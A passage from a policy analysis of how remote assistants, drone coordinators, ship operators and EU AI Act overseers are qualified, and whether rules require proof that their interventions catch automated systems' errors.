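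The update did not end the violations. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another case of a Waymo vehicle passing a school bus, in Austin on 25 March. On 9 November the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported finishing the update. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

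### What a driving licence leaves out

A driving licence shows that someone once knew the rules of the road and could handle a car. It also gives the employer a driving record to check, and Aurora says this is why it requires a licence. A history of drunk driving is a sensible reason to reject an applicant for any safety job, but none of the companies offered evidence that good drivers give better advice as remote assistants.

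The driving-skills part of a licence test is irrelevant to an assistant who only gives advice. Motional's few unlicensed assistants could not obtain a licence because of a physical disability, but their job doesn't require them to drive. The knowledge part is more useful, and Markey's concern about local rules has some force, since an assistant who doesn't know when traffic must stop for a school bus could give bad advice. But a Michigan licence doesn't show that its holder knows Texas law. Waymo says it teaches its Philippine staff local road rules, and a written test on each city's rules would be better evidence than a licence from elsewhere.

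In Austin, the assistant had to see whether a bus had its signals on, which did not depend on knowing the law. Companies can measure how well assistants judge a scene through cameras, provided they score the rare cases that matter separately from the rest. Suppose assistants receive 1,000 questions about school buses, and only 20 of the buses have their signals on. If the assistants miss five of those 20 and get everything else right, their accuracy is 99.5%, yet they have told cars they could pass a quarter of the loading buses. The laboratory research on rare targets gives some reason to expect errors of this kind.

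Surprise tests are much easier to run on remote assistants than on drivers or pilots. An assistant who sees only a screen may not be able to tell a recorded request from a live one. A company could mix recordings with known answers into ordinary shifts and score the replies. By the formula used for plant drills, 299 correct answers in a row would show at least 99% accuracy on that type of question. At 30 seconds each, the answers would take about two and a half hours, which the company could spread over several weeks and several assistants. Waymo already plays back recorded events in training.

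Switching between vehicles is another difficulty. An assistant who doesn't monitor the fleet joins each scene partway through and may leave it seconds later for another car in another city. The companies could compare answers given just after a switch with later answers about the same scene, and check whether accuracy falls when requests follow one another quickly. Waymo and Motional both measure performance partly by handling time, which could encourage assistants to answer before they have looked properly.

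A surge of requests could expose a shortage of assistants that an ordinary week would not. Waymo's figures imply about 34 rides per assistant per hour. If each ride produced one 30-second request, assistants would be busy for only 17 minutes of each hour. But if a power cut knocked out traffic lights across several cities and 1,000 cars requested help within a minute, seventy assistants could answer only 140 requests a minute, and the last car would wait about seven minutes. The wait could be longer because Waymo matches each request to someone certified for it. Stopping is safer than driving on when a car can't interpret the road, but stopped cars could block an ambulance.

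Individual test scores can't show whether a company could handle a surge of requests during an emergency. The company would need to run a drill in which recorded requests arrive at emergency rates, and record the longest waits and the assistants' accuracy under load. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service if necessary, a safeguard that individual training wouldn't provide.

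A reviewer could put these measurements together in much the same way as Koopman and Osyk did for test drivers:

harmful moves per mile = answers the car acts on per mile × share of those answers that are wrong and unsafe

In a hypothetical example, a fleet that drives four million miles a week and acts on one answer every 100 miles would act on 40,000 answers a week. If one in 2,000 of those answers were wrong and unsafe, the fleet would make 20 harmful moves a week. None of the seven companies disclosed either number on the right side of the formula.

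### Rules and bills in 2026

California already regulated some remote staff when the companies replied. Zoox said its training met the requirements in section 227.38(f) of the state's autonomous vehicle rules, and Nuro said the DMV reviewed its California-based assistants and added them to its permits. Both replies predate the new rules California adopted in April. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Zoox has to meet some federal conditions on training and reporting, but only because it operates under an exemption granted by NHTSA.

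Congress considered a national framework for driverless trucks and buses in the BUILD America 250 Act. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarises the bill. Despite the paper's title, only a House committee had passed it, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. Manufacturers would have to show in a safety case that a driverless commercial vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Time that remote staff spent monitoring a vehicle would count as driving time under the limits on working hours, so those limits would also address fatigue from monitoring.

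Remote drivers would need a commercial vehicle licence. The law firm Sidley says in *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) that this requirement also applies to remote assistants, while Peters and colleagues describe it as covering assistants who perform certain parts of the driving task. The difference matters to Aurora, whose assistants need only a basic licence. Training for a commercial licence would teach them how a heavy truck turns and stops, which is useful for suggesting a route, but the licence would not test how well they judge a scene through cameras.

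The bill would also require remote drivers, assistants and dispatchers to be in the United States or its territories (Hoodline, *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash*, 2026). The trucking company Bot Auto announced in August that it would use US-based assistants (Guthrie, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, 2026). Keeping these workers in the US may help with cybersecurity and legal oversight, but it does not prevent mistakes, since the assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan.

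Under a more promising provision, a committee would recommend how many vehicles one remote worker may be responsible for without reducing public safety, and consider what further qualifications and training staff need. In May, Pou (2026), a New Jersey representative, offered an amendment that would have had the committee examine whether remote assistants need training programmes, which suggests that lawmakers had settled little about the job.

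None of this would have covered Waymo's passenger cars. The leading bill on passenger vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act, had not won bipartisan agreement in its committee by June. The full House had neither debated nor voted on the BUILD Act by early November. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) thought a vote was unlikely before the new Congress, although the Democrat expected to lead the transport committee wanted to use the bill as a starting point.

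The District of Columbia came closer to regulating robotaxi assistants directly. Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* that a revised bill published in November would have let the city's regulator limit assistants' hours, set a ratio of assistants to vehicles and require assistants to hold a driving licence. Shorter hours could reduce fatigue and a ratio could reduce the queue when requests for help surge, while a licence addresses neither problem. The bill stalled in committee within a week, according to Collins (2026) in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*.

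## What four sets of rules require of supervisors

Germany has had rules since 2021 on who may assist a driverless car, a question American lawmakers were still arguing over in 2026. Regulators of drones, ships and artificial intelligence have since also had to work out how to regulate a supervisor whose job older licences were not designed to cover. Germany sets out the supervisor's education in detail, while the US drone proposal leaves training largely to the company. None of the four sets of rules specifies what share of failures the supervisor must handle correctly.

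### Germany's technical supervisor

In July 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a person who can switch off the automated driving remotely and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, must make sure someone carries out the supervisor's duties.

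The act lists four duties for the supervisor. The first applies when the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a stopped lorry. The vehicle then proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor must assess it and approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. Second, the supervisor must switch off the automated driving at once when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. Third, the supervisor must assess and respond to signals about the state of the equipment. Fourth, if the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and take any steps needed to protect traffic.

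All four duties start when the vehicle reports something, so the supervisor does not have to watch continuously. The manufacturer must build a vehicle that detects its own limits and stops safely by itself, including when it loses its radio connection. The vehicle must also not carry out a manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor if it would endanger people. This arrangement is close to Waymo's and has the same weakness when the vehicle does not detect its own mistake.

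The 2022 regulation implementing the act requires supervisors to have a degree in engineering or a state-certified technician's qualification, in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering. They also need training on the vehicle and a driving licence for its class, and the manufacturer must offer a course that covers the automated functions and the supervisor's tasks. None of the seven American companies that answered Senator Markey described a comparable entry requirement for its remote assistants.

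An engineering education is good evidence that someone can perform the third duty, because a person who understands sensors and brakes will probably make better sense of a warning that one is degraded. It is much weaker evidence for the first duty, because deciding from a screen whether a car can safely cross a solid line requires judging a traffic scene quickly, which engineering exams don't test. A diploma might not have prevented the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

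The requirement may also give companies a reason to assign more vehicles to each desk, and the act sets no maximum. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 35 of them. If all five must be engineers or certified technicians, adding desks is expensive. Each supervisor could then have a longer queue, even though the rule is meant to ensure that a capable person answers.

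The manufacturer must satisfy Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority that the vehicle meets the technical requirements before the vehicle may operate. Neither the act nor the regulation requires anyone to show how often supervisors approve the right manoeuvre. But the act requires the keeper to store data that would help to find out, including the number and times of approved manoeuvres, the quality of the data connection, and records of accidents and near misses.

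An investigator could use Germany's log to count how many approvals led to a near miss. The count would leave out wrong approvals that did no harm, as in Austin, and safe manoeuvres that a supervisor refused. To find those, a second supervisor would have to judge a random sample of the same scenes without knowing the first one's answers. Germany has the log but does not require the scoring that would make it evidence of supervisors' performance.

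### Drones without certified pilots

The United States has proposed to move in the opposite direction. Under Part 107, the existing rules for small commercial drones, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies each remote pilot individually. Applicants must pass a multiple-choice test of aeronautical knowledge but don't have to show an examiner that they can fly. Operators normally need a waiver to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight.

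In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make such flights routine. The FAA (2025) said it aimed to provide a "predictable and clear pathway for safe, routine, and scalable" operations. The rule would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds and flying no higher than 400 feet, for work such as deliveries, crop spraying and surveying.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs at companies whose operations carry more risk because of the size, weight, speed or number of their drones. An operations supervisor would answer for overall safety and staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a certificate from the FAA, but the company would need an operating certificate, which the FAA would issue only after a thorough review. The company would also have to set up a training programme and a safety management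 system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. Lower-risk operators would need only a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly.

The rule was still not final in early December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version had been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July, and that the legal deadline was 7 December. In January the FAA had reopened public comment only on right of way and on the devices that let drones detect other aircraft electronically, not on the qualifications of flight coordinators.

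The FAA bases its reasoning on the coordinator's role, which would be to give high-level commands through an automated system, not to control the aircraft directly (DLA Piper, 2025). In the FAA's view, certifying individuals does not suit the aircraft and operations it has in mind, according to the Transportation Trades Department's *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight” Commercial* (2025), a letter from a federation of 39 unions that opposes this part of the proposal. Traditional pilot certificates are meant for someone who controls the aircraft, watches the instruments and looks out for other traffic.

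Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that industry leaders praised the move from individual to organisational responsibility because it relieves pilots of undue liability and suits operators with large fleets. There is also a good safety argument for holding the operating company responsible, since it controls the rosters, the displays and the number of drones per coordinator, all of which affect whether a coordinator notices a fault. But Uber had similar control over its drivers' work and rarely looked at the footage of them. Organisational responsibility works only if someone outside the company checks how it uses that control.

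The unions object that the person on the ground still has many of a pilot's responsibilities, and they want remote pilots to meet the same standard of training and certification as commercial pilots. Pilot Institute instead compared flight coordinators with airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground (DroneXL, 2025). Dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training, but flight coordinators would face no comparable standard test. The company wanted coordinators to hold the existing drone certificate with an additional rating for automated flights beyond sight. It sells pilot training, so it has a commercial interest in that requirement. The existing certificate is based on a written exam, so requiring it would add little evidence about how well coordinators can intervene unless the new rating included a practical test.

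The most specific dispute is over hours of supervised experience. The FAA proposed five and asked whether that was enough. The Transportation Trades Department called it too low, because airline and charter operations require at least 25 hours with a check pilot on flights that carry paying customers. It also objected that coordinators could complete the five hours in training, which never fully reproduces a real operation. The unions are right to worry about transfer of training, meaning whether skills learned in training carry over to real operations, because the pilots discussed earlier mishandled familiar emergencies that came in unfamiliar forms.

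But more hours of ordinary flying would provide surprisingly little evidence about intervention. Suppose a delivery takes ten minutes and a drone needs its coordinator to step in once in 1,000 flights. Five hours is 30 flights, and the chance that a trainee sees no intervention at all is

0.999³⁰ ≈ 97%

Under the unions' longer programme of 25 hours, or 150 flights, a trainee would still have an 86% chance of finishing without once making the kind of intervention that makes them a safeguard. Five hours in a simulator with a staged fault every ten minutes would include 30 interventions. By the formula for plant drills, 29 successes in a row are enough to show a success rate of at least 90%, though only for a coordinator who expects a fault every ten minutes. A sensible rule would specify the faults as well as the hours, and require some real flights to check that the skill carries over from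 the simulator.

The unions also want something like airline line checks, in which an examiner observes a crew on a normal flight. Line checks would show whether a coordinator follows procedures and keeps watching on an ordinary day, but few would include a fault. According to Commercial UAV News, the Air Line Pilots Association wants more than hours or checks. It wants a safety case for the whole system that covers failure modes and the interaction between people and automation. Of the demands made on the FAA, this comes closest to a demand for proof that interventions work.

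The comments from AOPA (2025), which represents 300,000 private pilots, concentrated instead on who must give way. The proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but only in the controlled airspace around busier airports. In many other places, those aircraft would have to give way to the drone. AOPA points out that at least 17,000 aircraft in the United States have no electrical system and so can't carry the standard transmitter. It also cites a 2017 modelling study in which a pilot's chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50%, and well under 10% for the smallest drones.

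A flight coordinator could do little about such an encounter. If the drone can't detect the other aircraft, the coordinator's screen probably won't show it either, and a pilot's certificate would not change that. Whatever the FAA decides about certificates, reducing this hazard requires better sensors or a different right-of-way rule.

AOPA also mentions, without speculating about the cause, two Amazon delivery drones that hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other in October 2025. A supervisor who noticed the first crash might have had time to hold back the second drone. The FAA would learn more about supervisors from a record of how often they take or miss such chances than from their training files.

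Part 108 would create some of that record. Companies would have to keep training records and the names of the staff assigned to each flight. They would also have to report precautionary landings, losses of control, malfunctions that send a drone into unauthorised airspace, and any damage above $500. These reports may include both successful interventions, such as a precautionary landing, and missed ones, such as a drone that strays. The FAA could not calculate a success rate from the reports alone, because they don't show how many of the faults a coordinator could have corrected. It could ask for that figure when it decides, case by case, whether a company may fly several drones at once.

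### Ships with a master ashore

Seafarers' certificates are based on the 1978 international convention on training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW). The convention applies to people serving on board seagoing ships, so it does not cover someone who directs a ship from an office, even if they do much of the same work as an officer on the bridge.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for maritime autonomous surface ships. An IMO working group agreed early on that every such ship should have a human master, whatever its level of autonomy. The master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary. The work also covers remote operations centres and the training of their staff.

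The first version of the code is binding only in countries that write it into their own law. Under the timetable that the IMO's safety committee set in 2025, this voluntary version was due in 2026, and governments would gather experience with it before a mandatory code was adopted by July 2030 and took effect in January 2032. Until a common rule exists, the country where a ship is registered has to decide what its remote operators need to know.

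The requirement that a master have the means to intervene mostly concerns equipment, such as communications, displays and controls. A ship could meet it with a reliable satellite link and an emergency stop, even if its master learns of a problem too late to use them. Haagensen (2026), an executive at the marine survey company Ocean Infinity, describes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* how the company oversees several vessels at once from shore. He thinks experience at sea still matters, but warns that immediate physical intervention is not always possible and that companies must design recovery processes in advance.

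Supervisors of ships usually have more time to respond than supervisors of cars. Two vessels that approach each other head-on at 15 knots each, starting six nautical miles apart, meet after 12 minutes. If an operator ashore needs five minutes to understand one ship's situation and act, that is ample time for a single ship. But if a communications fault affects three ships in similar situations at once, the operator finishes with the second after ten minutes and has only two minutes left for the third. The mandatory code could deal with this by requiring a drill with several ships in trouble, as in the case of one operator for several reactors.

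Regulators could reasonably start with a voluntary code, because few autonomous ships are in service and nobody yet knows which skills their operators use most. Requiring a detailed certificate now might lock in the wrong syllabus for decades. But years of experience under the code will help regulators identify those skills only if governments collect data on operators' interventions, including those that came too late.

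### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many more kinds of supervisor. Its oversight duties, in Articles 14 and 26, apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores exams or decides who gets credit, and to AI in some regulated products, including many medical devices. They do not apply directly to cars, aircraft or ships, which mostly have their own EU safety laws, so the act matters more to doctors who check diagnostic software than to test drivers or pilots.

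Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide to ignore or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if the deployer controls them. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

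The act prescribes no diploma, course length or exam. This flexibility suits a law that covers both radiology and recruitment, but it leaves the deployer to decide what "necessary" means. The act improves on most licences by also requiring that supervisors have authority. A competent recruiter may still be useless as a safeguard if reversing an unfair rejection requires a director's permission.

Neither the provider nor the deployer has an explicit duty to measure how often the people overseeing a system catch its mistakes. The provider must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation, and it knows how the system fails but not who will be watching it. The deployer, which knows its staff, must appoint suitable people but may never have seen the system's typical errors. The division of duties between Boeing and the airlines left a similar gap over MCAS.

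For the item on automation bias, a provider can make overseers aware of the bias with a paragraph in the manual or a warning on the screen. But the physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, and wrong advice still misled them. Documenting awareness is easy, but it is a poor substitute for measuring how often overseers follow wrong advice.

The act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their face or another physical trait. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The second reviewer adds less protection if a close lookalike fools both, so a deployer would have to test pairs of reviewers to find out how much the second one helps.

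Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards were late. The duties would instead start once standards or other support were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal would also soften a separate duty on companies, in force since February 2025, to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Governments and the Commission would instead encourage companies to do so. The proposal would keep the Article 26 requirement for competent overseers.

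### What could count as proof of effective oversight

The missing standards matter because a provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the final version calls for tests with representative users, providers will have a strong reason to run them, but most will probably just describe their oversight measures if that is all it calls for.

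*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding definition, which judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under that definition, a company can't claim effective oversight merely because it has appointed a supervisor. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

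They describe three levels of effectiveness, each harder to reach than the last. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person finds errors that the system has not reported. At the highest, the person corrects the system's wrong outputs without changing the right ones, so that the two together do better than either would alone.

An example shows why the highest level needs its own measurement. An AI assesses 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. The overseer corrects 30 of those, which is a respectable catch rate of 60%, but also overturns 40 correct assessments. The final number of errors is

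50 − 30 + 40 = 60

The overseer has caught most of the machine's mistakes but made the overall results worse. To avoid this, the overseer could overturn no more than 30 of the 950 correct assessments, or about 3%. The two kinds of error may differ in severity, so a company might accept more of one to avoid the other. A test that counted only the errors an overseer caught would miss the correct outputs the overseer rejected, which were also the more common problem in the lung trial.

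Gaube and colleagues also list what an overseer needs. The relevant information must be available in time, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A suitable intervention must be feasible, and the overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to carry it out. Training helps mainly with noticing, interpretation and skill. It can't supply information that the system never displays or authority that an employer withholds.

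Gaube and colleagues propose a template in which a company records the task, the AI system, the overseers and their powers, the signals they receive, and how they decide and intervene. The company fills it in separately for people who check individual outputs, people who look for trends over weeks, and people who enforce the rules. The researchers tried it on recruitment, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the recruitment case, filling it in showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

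A completed template can show that nobody has the job of checking rejected applicants, which is useful to learn before anyone is harmed. A regulator could ask for such a document now. But it is only process evidence, so it cannot show that the person with that job finds the applicants who were wrongly rejected. The template calls for measurable results, such as lower error rates, but the company decides how low those rates should be.

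### Appointing a person or demonstrating an intervention

The four sets of rules compare as follows:

| Rules | Who needs to be competent | How they show it | Must anyone show that interventions work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Road Traffic Act | Technical supervisor | Engineering or technician's qualification, training on the vehicle, driving licence | No success rate required, but the keeper must log interventions |
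| Part 108 (proposed) | Operations supervisor and flight coordinators | The company's training and records, with no FAA certificate | No success rate required, but the company must report certain failures |
| IMO code (voluntary at first) | Master and remote operators | No established international certificate for work ashore | The master must have the means to intervene |
| EU AI Act | People the deployer assigns to oversight | The deployer's judgement, with no set exam | The provider must make effective oversight possible, with no set catch rate |

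All four sets of rules mainly impose a duty to appoint a suitable person. A duty to demonstrate that supervisors can intervene effectively would require a company to test them on realistic failures, in the system they will use, and show that they handle enough of those failures. The closest existing model is the US nuclear regulator's validation of new control rooms with ordinary crews.

A duty to appoint qualified supervisors is easier to enforce than a duty to show how well they perform. An inspector can check a diploma or training record in minutes, before the first vehicle leaves the depot, and a court can tell whether the company complied. The duty also works for systems too new to have any data. It gives supervisors a formal position from which to refuse unsafe work and, under the AI Act, authority, which a test score cannot give them. It may be the only duty a small organisation can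 meet without help. If an employer's software assesses 200 applicants a year and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes ten errors a year, so the employer would need almost three years to accumulate the 29 that could show that a supervisor catches 90% of errors.

Staged errors would shorten that to a few days. The employer could mix 29 invented applications with known mistakes into the ordinary work and remove them before they affected anyone. A provider could supply the same set to all its customers, which would spread the cost and share what it knows about the system's failures with the people who have to catch them.

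A demonstration has the advantage of testing the whole arrangement, including the equipment supervisors use. In the Halden simulator, all seven licensed crews failed to respond in time to a leaking valve that their display showed as closed. Their employer would have met any duty to appoint qualified people, but a demonstration would have revealed the problem with the display. Demonstration would also be fairer to capable people without the prescribed degree. The German rules would exclude a former bus driver who lacked the degree, even if the driver judged traffic scenes on a screen better than an engineer.

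Companies could game such a duty. A company that designed its own test might stage only obvious errors, warn its staff, or enter its best people, and a pass would then be weaker evidence than a diploma from an independent university. The regulator would have to control which failures are staged and which supervisors are tested, and companies would have to repeat at least part of the test after major software updates. Many regulators lack the staff and expertise this would require.

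The amount of evidence required could depend on how much a company relies on the supervisor for safety. If a vehicle stops safely whenever its supervisor fails to respond, the company needs less proof that the supervisor responds quickly, but it still needs proof that the supervisor doesn't approve dangerous manoeuvres. A drone company that relies on a coordinator to prevent collisions should have to show how often coordinators prevent them. If it can't, the FAA could still let it fly, provided the rest of its safety case holds up assuming the coordinator prevents no collisions.
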